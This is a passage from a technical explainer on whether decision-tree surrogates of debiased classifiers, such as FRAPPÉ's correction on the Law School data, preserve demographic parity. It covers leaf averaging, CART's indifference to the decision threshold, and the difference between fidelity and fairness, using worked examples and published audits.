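The experiment makes more sense if T was a neural network, because the bank would then need a readable copy. In that case, the tree's shape and the lack of a fairness objective could both have contributed to the loss, in unknown proportions.

FRAPPÉ may also have been a difficult case for a tree. The trees that Di Gennaro and colleagues trained to predict flips had higher F1 scores for COMMOD than for FRAPPÉ at every depth, on both Law School and COMPAS. An F1 score is high only if a tree finds most of the flips and raises few false alarms. An example in the 2024 paper suggests why COMMOD was easier. For a forerunner of COMMOD with a P-rule of 0.68, Di Gennaro and colleagues fitted a tree of depth 2 that used only "cluster", family income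 and LSAT score. One leaf predicted a flip for students with a scaled cluster value of at most 0.9 and a scaled LSAT score of at most 0.47.

So trees seem to suit COMMOD's flips better than FRAPPÉ's. This could be tested by fitting a tree to COMMOD's own correction, r, and replacing r with the tree, though nobody would need to do so in practice because r is already readable. If the P-rule held up, FRAPPÉ's drop would be at least partly due to how it spreads its flips, and not to explaining a correction afterwards. If the P-rule fell as far as it did with FRAPPÉ, the case against post-hoc trees would be much stronger.

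Di Gennaro and colleagues also don't say which fairness penalty FRAPPÉ used. The choice could affect how many people score just above zero, where a small error in the correction is enough to reverse the decision. Two models with similar P-rules can leave different people in that position.

### One dataset and probably one run

Di Gennaro and colleagues used one random seed for most of their results because changing the seed changes the train-test split, and therefore the base model, which makes it hard to show accuracy, P-rule and flips together. Their 20-seed test of COMMOD's stability didn't include FRAPPÉ or any trees. The F1 scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations, but the description of the tree replacement doesn't mention repeated runs.

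The results may vary between runs. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained several debiasing methods ten times each and looked at whose decisions changed. On COMPAS, an adversarial method changed 16.5% of decisions in an average run, but only 1.5% of people had their decision changed in all ten. On Adult, the figures were 11.6% and 4.2%. A deterministic method changed the same people's decisions every time. Krco and colleagues didn't test FRAPPÉ, which may be steadier. But if FRAPPÉ's correction also varies between runs, so will a tree fitted to it, and we can't tell from one run how much the tree's P-rule usually drops.

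The size of the test set also matters. If the experiment used the version with 1,823 applicants, the test set had about 547 people. Suppose 16% of them belonged to the minority, as in the larger version, and the majority received positive decisions half the time. The minority would then number about 87, and reversing one decision within it would move the P-rule by about 0.02. Eleven reversals would cover the whole height of the chart. If the experiment used the larger version, with 20,798 students, the test set would include nearly 1,000 people from the minority, and eleven reversals would move the P-rule by only about 0.02 in total. These figures are rough, and comparing two models on the same people removes some of the noise, but the same gap on the chart would still mean much more with the larger dataset.

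The way Di Gennaro and colleagues picked the models may also have biased the comparison. They calculated fairness and accuracy on the test set, so they probably matched FRAPPÉ and COMMOD on the same people they later used to judge the tree. If a FRAPPÉ model was picked for its high P-rule on those people, a little of that P-rule is likely due to luck. The tree makes slightly different decisions, so it would lose part of that luck even if it was just as fair as FRAPPÉ on new applicants. COMMOD was selected the same way but wasn't replaced by a tree, so it would keep the benefit of its luck. This effect is probably small with a large test set, but it always works against the tree.

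The appendix covers only Law School and the P-rule, while the rest of the paper also covers COMPAS and equalized odds. A tree could do better or worse on COMPAS or on equalized odds. Equalized odds depends on which successful and unsuccessful people get positive decisions, so a tree that restores many of the base model's decisions could affect it differently from the P-rule.

The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2025 after review on OpenReview. Its code is public, but there seems to be no published replication of the tree experiment. A replication would need very little computing, since it involves fitting a regression tree to a few thousand numbers. The most informative additions would be FRAPPÉ's own P-rule on the same chart and a linear copy of T to compare with the tree, with enough seeds to show how much the results vary.

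## Why does a tree fitted to the correction lose some of its effect?

When a tree replaces FRAPPÉ's T, everyone in a leaf gets the leaf's average correction. Even if that average is close to each person's own correction, it may be too small to move some of their scores across zero. A leaf can also contain people from both groups, so some of the correction meant for one group goes to the other. Either effect can undo flipped decisions and the fairness gain they produced.

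No published study seems to have measured these effects on a fairness correction. The examples in this section are derivations with invented numbers unless a source is named.

### Averaging within a leaf

Suppose five applicants from group A, the disadvantaged group, end up in the same leaf. The base model rejects all five, and FRAPPÉ's correction changes three of those rejections to approvals.

| Base logit | Correction T | Base logit + T | Flipped by T? | Base logit + leaf average | Flipped by the tree? |
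|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | yes | +0.14 | yes |
| −0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 | yes | −0.06 | no |
| −0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 | yes | −0.26 | no |
| −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | no | −0.46 | no |
| −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | no | −0.66 | no |

The five corrections add up to 1.7, so the leaf average is 0.34. This is enough for the applicant at −0.2, but not for those at −0.4 and −0.6. Averaging moves some of their correction to the applicants at −0.8 and −1.0, whom the bank refuses anyway. The total correction in the leaf is the same, but most of it no longer changes a decision.

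The bank in the earlier example accepts 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 60 of 100 from group B, so its P-rule is 0.50. Suppose 30 of the refused applicants in group A fall into six leaves like this one. FRAPPÉ flips the decisions for 18 of them, which raises group A's acceptances to 48 and the P-rule to 0.80. The tree keeps only six of those flips, so the bank accepts 36 people from group A and the P-rule is 0.60.

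The tree loses some of the effect because CART chooses each leaf's value to minimize squared error. A single correction of 0.7 for all five applicants in the leaf would flip the same three decisions as FRAPPÉ does. CART uses 0.34 instead, because 0.7 would raise the leaf's sum of squared errors from 0.27 to 0.92.

The flips in this leaf are also fragile because all three applicants end only 0.1 above zero. FRAPPÉ's distance term gives some reason to expect narrow margins, since raising a logit further than necessary increases the distance from the base model. But a fairness penalty based on average probabilities would reward raising it further. We would need FRAPPÉ's actual scores to tell how narrow the margins usually are.

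### CART doesn't take the threshold into account

CART chooses the split that most reduces the sum of squared errors. If a split sends n_L cases to the left and n_R to the right, the reduction is

n_L × n_R / (n_L + n_R) × (average correction on the left − average correction on the right)²

The base logit doesn't appear in this formula, so CART chooses splits that separate large corrections from small ones, whether or not the difference changes anyone's decision.

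The tree reverses one of the debiased model's decisions only if its error is larger than the debiased logit and in the opposite direction. An applicant with a debiased logit of +0.1 loses the loan if the tree's correction is 0.2 too low. An applicant with a debiased logit of +2.0 keeps the loan even if the correction is 1.0 too low, although the squared error is 25 times as large. A tree can therefore greatly reduce its total error by fixing errors that would not have reversed any decisions.

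The same problem comes up in public policy, where researchers use trees to find subgroups whose risk is above some threshold. Li and Wang (2026), in *Policy Targeting with Binary Classification Trees*, prove that CART can miss such a subgroup entirely. When risk rises linearly with an evenly spread feature and the tree has one split, CART always splits in the middle of the feature's range, wherever the threshold is.

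Their algebra also applies to a correction. Suppose that the correction T rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.8 across the range of some feature, and that every applicant needs a correction of more than 0.7 to get a loan. T flips the top eighth of applicants. CART splits at the midpoint, which gives leaf averages of 0.2 and 0.6, so the tree flips nobody. Splitting where T reaches 0.7 would instead give averages of 0.35 and 0.75, and the tree would flip the same applicants as T.

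Li and Wang also tested this on data from 1,916 US rural hospitals, looking for groups with more than a 35% chance of closing within two years. They compared CART with a method that chooses the last split on each path based on the 35% threshold. Both methods found the same two groups of hospitals with heavy losses, but only the threshold-based method found a group of for-profit hospitals with better margins that took more than 63 days to collect payment.

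The problem remains when a tree learns from another model's scores instead of recorded outcomes, as a surrogate does. *Modifying Final Splits of Classification Tree for Fine-tuning Subpopulation Target* (Wang, Jiao and Wang, 2025) proves this for a tree with one split on one feature. If the threshold lies between the two leaf averages, and the score at CART's split isn't exactly at the threshold, a different split puts more people on the correct side of the threshold. In simulations with deeper trees that imitated a random forest, trees whose final splits took the threshold into account made fewer errors than CART trees in 73.6% of 288 settings.

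However, the improvements were small. With the best settings for each of the 24 simulated tasks, the threshold-aware trees reduced the error rate by at most 1.1 percentage points, and in two tasks they did slightly worse. So most of the errors probably came from the coarseness of the trees rather than from where CART put the final splits. A fairness correction may be a harder case, because Wang and colleagues used the same threshold for everyone. With FRAPPÉ, the correction that an applicant needs depends on the base logit, but the tree is fitted without that logit.

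The errors can be much larger in a tree with only one split. Elmachtoub, Liang and McNellis (2020), in *Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, fitted a tree to the travel times of two roads, using one feature that ranged from 0 to 1. One road was faster below 0.28 and the other above it. CART split at 0.62, and both leaves predicted that the same road would be faster, so the tree chose the slower road for 28% of feature values. A tree that split at 0.28 would have chosen correctly every time. The data had 10,000 cases and no noise, so a shortage of data can't explain the result.

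### Two groups in the same leaf

So far, everyone in the leaf has belonged to group A. Suppose instead that a leaf has equal numbers from both groups, and that T gives +0.5 to group A and −0.5 to group B. The average is 0, so the tree leaves the base model's decisions unchanged. If group A had base logits of −0.3 and group B had +0.3, FRAPPÉ would accept group A and refuse group B, and the tree would do the opposite.

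The result is worse for a minority. If group A makes up only 20% of the leaf, the average correction is −0.3, so the tree lowers the logits of the people FRAPPÉ was meant to help.

Neither FRAPPÉ's correction T nor the tree uses the sensitive attribute, so neither can give different corrections to two people with identical features. Both can separate the groups only through features that are correlated with group membership. But T can combine all the features at once, whereas a path of depth d in a tree uses at most d of them. If group membership shows up as a weak pattern across many features, a shallow tree will miss most of that pattern.

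Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features, each of which applies to 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The features are independent within each group, the groups are the same size, and the correction T is 0.1 × (number of features that apply − 5). On average, six features apply to a person in group A and four to a person in group B, so the average corrections are +0.10 and −0.10, a difference of 0.20.

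A tree of depth 2 can check only two features on each path. Its leaves look like this:

| Features that apply, of the two checked | Share of group A in the leaf | Share of group B in the leaf | Leaf average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 16% | +0.13 |
| One (two leaves together) | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| Neither | 16% | 36% | −0.13 |

The average correction is now about +0.026 for group A and −0.026 for group B. The difference between the groups has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.05, roughly a quarter of its original size. If the tree could split on group membership, a single split would restore the whole difference, but the bank would need to know every applicant's group when it decides.

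There would be much less mixing with one strongly correlated feature. Adult's relationship feature, which Ţifrea and colleagues linked to T, includes the categories husband and wife, so one split on it separates many of the men from many of the women. How much a tree loses through mixing therefore depends on the dataset.

### Does averaging always hurt the disadvantaged group?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, offer a general theory of replacing people's scores with averages. They consider a college or an employer that sorts applicants into cells by some of their features, as a decision tree does, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average qualification score. They assume that one group is disadvantaged, meaning that fewer of its members have the features that lead to high scores.

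Under these assumptions, they prove that there is always a more complex rule that is at least as good at every admission rate and, at some rates, admits both better-qualified people and a larger share of the disadvantaged group. They prove this by finding a cell with disadvantaged applicants who are above its average, or advantaged applicants who are below it, and moving those applicants into a cell of their own. In their example, a college stops reading admissions essays, and disadvantaged students who write excellent ones lose the chance to show that skill.

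The theorem compares the simple rule with some better rule, which need not be the original score, so it doesn't show that a surrogate tree must be bad for fairness. For example, if the college put everyone in one cell and admitted people at random, the disadvantaged group would get its full share of places, which is more than under the original score. The college would admit less qualified students, but the result would be closer to demographic parity.

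Averaging tends to blur differences between groups. This can narrow the gap when the differences favour the advantaged group, as in a qualification score, but it tends to widen the gap again when they favour the disadvantaged group, as in a fairness correction. This is probably the main reason to worry more about a surrogate for a correction than about one for an ordinary model.

Studies of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", are roughly consistent with this. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026), students made of many decision trees had demographic parity gaps 0.013 smaller than their teachers' on average across eight datasets. The paper attributes this to a smaller model smoothing out some of the differences when it is trained on the teacher's probabilities.

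The results in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) are mixed. On Adult, the gap between men and women was almost the same in the student (0.176) as in the teacher (0.180), but the gap between racial groups widened from 0.240 to 0.256. The racial gap is less reliable because it is measured between the highest and lowest of four groups, and a group needed only 20 test cases to be included. In both papers, the students imitated a whole model rather than a fairness correction, so the results are only indirect evidence about FRAPPÉ with a tree.

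### Averaging can also create flips

A tree fitted to a correction can even be fairer than the correction itself. This can happen with the same five applicants and the same five corrections if the corrections are assigned in a different order.

| Base logit | Correction T | Base logit + T | Base logit + leaf average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.14 |
| −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.06 |
| −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.26 |
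| −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.46 |
| −1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.66 |

FRAPPÉ now flips nobody in the leaf, but the tree flips the applicant at −0.2. With six such leaves, and no flips elsewhere, the P-rule would be 0.50 under FRAPPÉ and 0.60 under the tree. Both examples have a leaf average of 0.34 and a sum of squared errors of 0.27, so the bank can't tell from the squared error whether the tree has lost flips or gained them.

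In the first example, the large corrections go mostly to applicants fairly close to zero, while in the second they go to those furthest away. If the average applicant in a leaf is still below zero after the correction, averaging tends to lose flips in the first case and create them in the second. FRAPPÉ's distance term favours the first case because it penalizes changes to close calls less than changes to firm refusals. This is a reason to expect a tree to lose more flips than it creates.

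This is only a tendency, because T may not follow the base logits closely. If the corrections within a leaf were unrelated to the base logits, and the base logits were evenly spread, averaging would change which people flip but not, on average, how many. If the average applicant in a leaf ends up above zero, averaging can also move some of the others above zero. These new flips don't always help, because the P-rule falls if the tree accepts extra people from group B.

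### The price of a lost flip

How much a lost flip matters depends on the groups' sizes and acceptance rates. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that it is best to use a fixed number of flips on one group, which gives a simple way to calculate this.

Suppose that groups A and B have n_A and n_B applicants, and that the base model accepts a people from group A and b from group B, with a lower acceptance rate in group A. The bank can make K flips. It uses j of them to accept people from group A and the other K − j to refuse people from group B. As long as group A's rate doesn't overtake group B's, the P-rule is

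(n_B / n_A) × (a + j) / (b − K + j)

The derivative with respect to j is

(n_B / n_A) × (b − a − K) / (b − K + j)²

The sign of the derivative depends on b − a − K, which doesn't contain j. As j increases, the P-rule therefore either rises all the way or falls all the way, so the best choice is to use every flip on the same group. That group is A if K is less than b − a, and B if K is greater. (The published derivative has the two acceptance counts the wrong way round, but the conclusion is correct.)

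If the groups are the same size, accepting more people from group A is at least as good as refusing more from group B, because refusals alone reach parity after b − a flips. Refusing people from group B can be better when group A is larger. Suppose the bank accepts 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 60 of 100 from group B. Ten more acceptances in group A would raise the P-rule from 0.50 to 0.58, but ten more refusals in group B would raise it to 0.60.

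When all the flips are acceptances in group A, each one adds 1/(n_A × group B's acceptance rate) to the P-rule. For the bank with 100 applicants in each group and a 60% acceptance rate in group B, that is 1/60, or about 0.017. The tree in the first example lost 12 flips, which accounts for the drop of 0.20. If group A had 20 applicants, each lost flip would lower the P-rule by about 0.083. Each flip a small group loses therefore lowers the P-rule by more, and the group also has less influence on the average in a mixed leaf.

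The same arithmetic explains the earlier drop in the bank's P-rule from 0.90 to 0.69. Losing nine acceptances in group A lowers it from 45/50 to 36/50, or 0.72, and gaining two in group B lowers it further to 36/52, or 0.69.

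## Can a surrogate agree with the model on nearly every case and still be less fair?

The tree in the bank example agrees with the debiased model on 189 of 200 applicants, but its P-rule is 0.69, compared with 0.90 for the model. The P-rule depends on which group the disagreements fall in and whether they turn acceptances into refusals or the reverse, but fidelity doesn't. So a surrogate can undo much of a fairness correction even when its fidelity is very high, and it can leave the P-rule unchanged when its fidelity is low.

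### How disagreements move the parity gap

Suppose we call it a wrong rejection when the surrogate refuses someone the model accepts, and a wrong acceptance when it accepts someone the model refuses. ("Wrong" here only means different from the model, whether or not the applicant would have repaid.) If both are shares of a group, then for that group

surrogate's acceptance rate = model's acceptance rate + wrong acceptances − wrong rejections

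infidelity = wrong acceptances + wrong rejections

where infidelity is 1 minus fidelity. The two kinds of error cancel in the first line and add up in the second. A group's acceptance rate can therefore move by at most the group's infidelity, and it moves that far only if all the errors are of one kind.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, so it can change by at most the sum of the groups' infidelities. The bank's tree reaches this limit. It wrongly rejects nine cases in group A and wrongly accepts two in group B, so the infidelities are 0.09 and 0.02. The parity gap rises by their sum, from 0.05 to 0.16.

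*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the surrogate's parity gap minus the model's exactly equals the difference between the two groups' average errors. An error counts as +1 when the surrogate accepts someone the model rejects, and −1 when it rejects someone the model accepts. This is simple arithmetic and holds for any two sets of decisions, although the paper presents it as a result about surrogates trained to imitate a model.

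Equal fidelity in both groups therefore doesn't protect fairness. If fidelity is 95% in each group, but the errors in group A are all wrong rejections and those in group B are all wrong acceptances, the fidelity gap is zero but the parity gap widens by 0.10.

Overall fidelity is even less informative, because it averages the groups' fidelities, weighted by group size. If all the errors fall in a group that makes up a tenth of the applicants, that group's infidelity is ten times the overall infidelity. To be certain from overall fidelity alone that the parity gap has moved by no more than 0.05, the bank needs a fidelity of 97.5% if the two groups are the same size, and 99.5% if the smaller group is 10% of applicants.

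### A P-rule of 0.60 at 98% fidelity

Suppose 900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority apply for loans, and the debiased model accepts half of each group, so its P-rule is 1. The table shows four surrogates for this model.

| The surrogate's errors | Fidelity | Minority accepted | Majority accepted | P-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong rejections in the minority | 98% | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
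| 20 wrong rejections in the majority | 98% | 50% | 47.8% | 0.96 |
| 10 wrong rejections and 10 wrong acceptances in the minority | 98% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 100 wrong rejections and 100 wrong acceptances, a tenth of each in the minority | 80% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The first three surrogates have the same fidelity, but their P-rules range from 0.60 to 1. The last one gets a fifth of all decisions wrong but has perfect parity.

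The damage can be worse if the model accepts few people. If it accepts only 5% of each group, five people from the minority get loans. If the surrogate wrongly rejects two of them, the P-rule falls to 0.60, but fidelity is still 99.8%.

Errors that cancel out for demographic parity may not cancel out for equalized odds, which is calculated separately for good payers and defaulters. Suppose the ten people wrongly refused in the third row of the table would all have repaid, and the ten wrongly accepted would all have defaulted. If 60 of the 100 minority applicants are good payers, the acceptance rate for those good payers falls by about 17 percentage points, while the P-rule stays the same.

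The first row is a worst case. If 20 errors were spread randomly across applicants, only about two would be in the minority. But a tree fitted to a fairness correction probably doesn't make its errors at random. It tends to lose more flips than it creates, and if the correction works mainly by accepting more people from the disadvantaged group, most of the lost flips will be wrong rejections in that group.

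A model often has many possible surrogates with similar fidelity but different levels of fairness, according to the review of earlier work in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). An organisation can therefore pick the surrogate that makes its model look fairest. Even an honest organisation that fits a single tree and checks only its fidelity won't know how fair that tree is compared with the alternatives.

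### When the correction changes few decisions

A surrogate can also have high fidelity to a debiased model while losing its fairness correction. In the COMPAS example from Di Gennaro and colleagues, COMMOD changed only 8% of the base model's decisions. A surrogate that ignored those changes and copied the base model would have 92% fidelity to the debiased model but be as unfair as the base model.

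In general, a surrogate that leaves out the correction has a fidelity of 1 minus the share of decisions the correction flips, so its fidelity is higher when the debiasing method changes fewer decisions. Surrogates for methods such as COMMOD, which try to keep flips to a minimum, can therefore have high fidelity without reproducing any of the flips.

The same applies to the tree that Di Gennaro and colleagues fitted to FRAPPÉ's correction. If the tree had given everyone a correction of zero, adding it to the base model would have changed no decisions, and its fidelity would have depended only on how many decisions FRAPPÉ had flipped. Even if the paper had reported a fidelity of, say, 90%, we would need FRAPPÉ's flip rate to know whether that was good.

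One remedy is to measure how much better the surrogate does than the base model. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a score of this type, borrowed from weather forecasting. For yes-or-no decisions it comes to

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreements with the model) / (reference's disagreements with the model)

where the reference can be any predictor that the user chooses. Burger used a constant prediction, but for a debiased model the base model seems the natural choice. A surrogate that ignores the correction then scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1.

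In the bank example, the base model disagrees with the debiased model on 25 applicants and the tree disagrees on 11, so the tree's skill is 1 − 11/25, or 0.56. The tree kept about 48% of the improvement in the P-rule, which its skill reflects much better than its fidelity of 94.5%. But skill doesn't account for groups either. A tree with ten disagreements that cancelled out within each group would have a skill of 0.60, only slightly higher, and would keep the P-rule at 0.90.

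Burger also found that a surrogate can perform well on average but poorly where it matters. In a test on artificial data, simple surrogates imitated a neural network around points close to its decision boundary. Their average skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood of a point, but only 0.26 in the area immediately around the point.

Something similar happens when small neural networks ("students") learn from larger debiased ones ("teachers"). *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) tested this on language and image tasks. The students generally agreed with their teachers on ordinary test cases but often diverged on cases designed to expose bias, and overall they lost some of the debiasing. In this study, bias means relying on misleading shortcuts in the data, such as the background of a photograph, so the results don't measure parity between groups.

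A student can also end up fairer than its teacher. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) measured demographic parity and equalized odds, and found that this could happen when the student was trained at a high "temperature", a setting that makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme. The teachers were ordinary models, though, so they had no fairness correction for the student to lose.

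### When the groups follow different rules

Errors also concentrate in one group when the model treats the groups differently but the surrogate applies one rule to everyone. In the example from Dai and colleagues, the cut-off was 5 for the majority and 6 for a minority of 27%. Suppose a surrogate uses 5 for everyone, as LIME nearly did, and 20% of the minority have values between 5 and 6. Overall fidelity is still 94.6%, but all the errors are wrong acceptances in the minority, whose acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher under the surrogate than under the model.

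If fairness is measured by the difference in acceptance rates, this surrogate would meet Dai and colleagues' definition of fairness-preserving only if the tolerance ε were at least 0.20. The definition doesn't include fidelity, so a surrogate could meet it with many errors or fail it with few. Dai and colleagues also suggest adding the fairness mismatch to the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises.

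They note that LIME's simple linear form may partly cause the problem, and that a shallow decision tree might do better. But the tree would have to split on group membership to reproduce both cut-offs, and the bank may not know an applicant's group when it decides.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested several possible causes of fidelity gaps by training logistic regressions and neural networks on artificial data and explaining them with LIME. When one group was scarce in the training data, the fidelity gap was at most 1.6 percentage points. When the link between a feature and the outcome differed strongly between the groups, the gap for neural networks reached 5.9 or 27.6 points, depending on whether the network could use the sensitive attribute. At least for LIME, a difference in how features relate to the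 outcome seems to matter far more than a shortage of data from one group.

A shallow tree fitted to FRAPPÉ's correction has the same problem when a leaf contains people from both groups, since the groups' average corrections there may differ because of features the tree leaves out.

### Fidelity gaps in real data

The most relevant audit is still the 2022 one by Balagopalan and colleagues. They used four datasets: Adult, a large version of the law school data (LSAC), intensive-care records (MIMIC) and defendants' records. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network without the sensitive attribute, and explained both with four methods. LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time. The other two each fit one surrogate to the whole model, either a shallow decision tree or a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

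The average difference in fidelity between groups ranged from 0.3 to 20.6 percentage points for LIME and from 0.1 to 7.4 points for the two whole-model surrogates. SHAP showed no gaps when it used all the features, but only because its explanations then reproduce the model's output by construction. Gaps appeared when it used fewer features.

They also reported the difference in average signed error, which by their theorem equals the change the surrogate makes to the parity gap. The table compares this difference with the fidelity gap for the decision trees, in percentage points.

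| Dataset | Model that the tree imitates | Model's parity gap | Fidelity gap | Change in parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 17.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Adult | Neural network | 16.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| LSAC | Logistic regression | 25.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| LSAC | Neural network | 13.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| MIMIC | Logistic regression | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| MIMIC | Neural network | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
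| Defendants | Logistic regression | 22.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Defendants | Neural network | 21.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The difference in fidelity between groups does not reliably predict how much the parity gap changes. For the neural network on Adult, fidelity differed by 3.4 points between men and women, but the parity gap changed by only 0.5 points. For the logistic regression on the defendants' records, fidelity was almost equal between the groups, yet the parity gap changed by 1.2 points.

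Most of the changes are small compared with the models' parity gaps. The exception is MIMIC, where the models were already close to parity and the trees changed the gap by about as much as its original size. A debiased model also has a small gap, by design, so even a modest error can be large in comparison.

These figures show only the size of each change, so some of the trees may have been fairer than the models they imitated. It is also unclear whether the errors come from yes-or-no decisions or from probabilities. If they come from probabilities, the changes are in average scores instead of acceptance rates. For LSAC, the figures are averages over pairs of five racial groups, which can hide a larger change for one group.

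In seven of the 16 combinations of dataset, model and whole-model surrogate, the majority group had the lowest fidelity. A bank that checks fidelity only for its smallest group could therefore miss lower fidelity in another group.

### Surrogates for debiased models

Balagopalan and colleagues also trained two debiased neural networks, using the same kind of adversary as COMMOD, and fitted surrogates to them. A bank that wants a tree to explain its debiased model is in a similar situation, although here each tree imitated a whole model rather than a separate correction. Debiasing had narrowed the parity gap from 13.7 to 9.0 points on LSAC and from 2.0 to 0.6 points on MIMIC.

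The trees agreed with the debiased models on 96.9% of cases for LSAC and 94.9% for MIMIC. With debiasing, the fidelity gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8 on LSAC and from 2.0 to 1.6 on MIMIC. The drop on LSAC overstates the effect of debiasing, because the original model was trained on data with equal numbers of passes and fails and the debiased one was not. An ordinary model trained without that balancing had a fidelity gap of 3.9 points.

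They didn't report the parity gaps of these trees, so we don't know how much of the debiasing survived. The trees may have preserved most of the improvement, but a fidelity of 95% or 97% is too low to guarantee that they preserved any. On LSAC, if the tree disagreed with the model on about 3.1% of cases in every group, the gap between two groups could move by up to 6.2 points, which is more than the 4.7 points that debiasing had gained. On MIMIC, the limit would be about 10 points, against a gain of 1.4 points.

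### What robust training fixed

Balagopalan and colleagues tried two ways of narrowing the fidelity gaps. For LIME, they trained each local surrogate twice, giving more weight the second time to the cases the first attempt got wrong. With neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets but made no difference on the defendants' records. Only the improvement on Adult was statistically significant, and at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). Gaps of 1 to 2 points often remained.

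For the trees, they repeated cases from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This didn't help on most datasets, and it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on MIMIC. That isn't very surprising, because rebalancing stops the majority from dominating the fit, but the majority often had the lowest fidelity anyway. Rebalancing also does nothing to make wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out, as parity requires.

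Removing information about group membership worked better. With MIMIC restricted to ten features that revealed almost nothing about a patient's sex, the fidelity gaps fell to 0.6 points or less. But the models then predicted death for only about 3% of patients, which makes them easy to imitate. A bank using a correction like FRAPPÉ's also can't adopt this remedy, because the correction needs features related to group membership to narrow the gap between groups.

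### Later audits of explanation quality

Other audits have examined whether explanations are equally good for different groups, but mostly for methods that score the importance of each feature. These methods don't produce a surrogate that could make decisions, so the results apply more to describing a model than to replacing it.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared six such methods on three datasets, including COMPAS. One of their measures of fidelity was how much a prediction changed when they added noise to the features that the explanation ranked as unimportant. This differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations, and 7 of the 11 involved neural networks. Across all their measures, 18.5% of 162 combinations showed a significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Each test compared only five averages per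 group, so it could easily have missed real differences.

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) found differences far more often. They tested six explanation methods on five language models and compared the explanations for male and female inputs. Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4% showed a significant difference, and 54.8% showed one of considerable size. The differences persisted when they trained models from scratch on sentence pairs that were identical except for gendered words, so biased training data can't be the whole cause. The rate is probably higher partly because the samples were larger, which makes small differences significant, and partly because the task in two of the datasets was to identify gender.

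Two papers from October 2026 suggest that fairness and the quality of explanations can change separately. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, a language model that classified text better than an older one still had a noticeable gap between groups in how well its explanations matched human reasons. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* describes an intervention that consistently changed measures of explanation quality but did not change the disparity between groups. An auditor who followed only the explanation measures would have thought that something important had changed. That study assigned groups using keywords in court documents, which only roughly indicate who was involved.

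People who read an explanation may not notice the problem either. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes research in which students judged simplified decision trees to be fairer than complex explanations, even when the underlying decisions were equally biased. A bank that replaces its correction with a tree could therefore make less fair decisions that seem fairer. To check, it would have to calculate the P-rule of the tree's own decisions on a test set, which takes no more data than calculating the fidelity gap.

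## Does a deeper tree restore the fairness?

If the P-rule of the tree's own decisions is too low, a deeper tree may help because it comes closer to FRAPPÉ's correction. But the improvement is slow when the correction depends on several features, and it is limited by the size of the training data. A tree deep enough to keep most of the flips may also be too large to read.

### What each extra level adds

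Each level can double the number of leaves, so a tree has at most 512 leaves at depth 9 and 1,024 at depth 10. A tree has one value per leaf, so it can't exactly copy a correction that has more distinct values than the tree has leaves. *Affine-invariant Cubic Newton with Weak Learners* (2026) gives the general rule that a tree of depth J can't put n different people in separate leaves if 2^J is less than n. The smaller version of the Law School data would have about 1,276 people in the training set, so giving each person a separate leaf would take at least 11 levels. The larger version would have about 14,559 people and take at least 14 levels. So unless many people had the same correction, no tree of depth 2 to 9 could have copied FRAPPÉ's correction exactly.

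The tree can be inexact as long as its errors are too small to reverse decisions. Suppose T is a linear function of five independent, evenly spread features, and each feature's contribution spans 2 logits. With plenty of data, CART always halves the feature with the widest remaining range. After ten levels it has halved each feature twice, leaving intervals 0.5 logits wide. The leaf's value corresponds to the middle of each interval, so it can be wrong by up to 0.25 logits per feature, or 1.25 logits in total.

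The table extends this to other depths. The typical error is the root mean square. The last column shows how many of the applicants whom FRAPPÉ accepts with a logit of +0.1 would lose their loans under the tree, assuming they are evenly spread within the leaves.

| Depth | Leaves | Largest error | Typical error | Applicants at +0.1 whom the tree refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 2.50 | 0.65 | 44% |
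| 10 | 1,024 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 38% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 27% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 11% |

Halving the error takes five more levels, which means 32 times as many leaves. The tree of depth 10 fits well by the usual measure, accounting for 94% of the variation in T. It would almost never refuse an applicant at +1.0, but it would refuse more than a third of those at +0.1. How much fairness a deeper tree restores therefore depends heavily on how many of FRAPPÉ's flips land close to the decision threshold.

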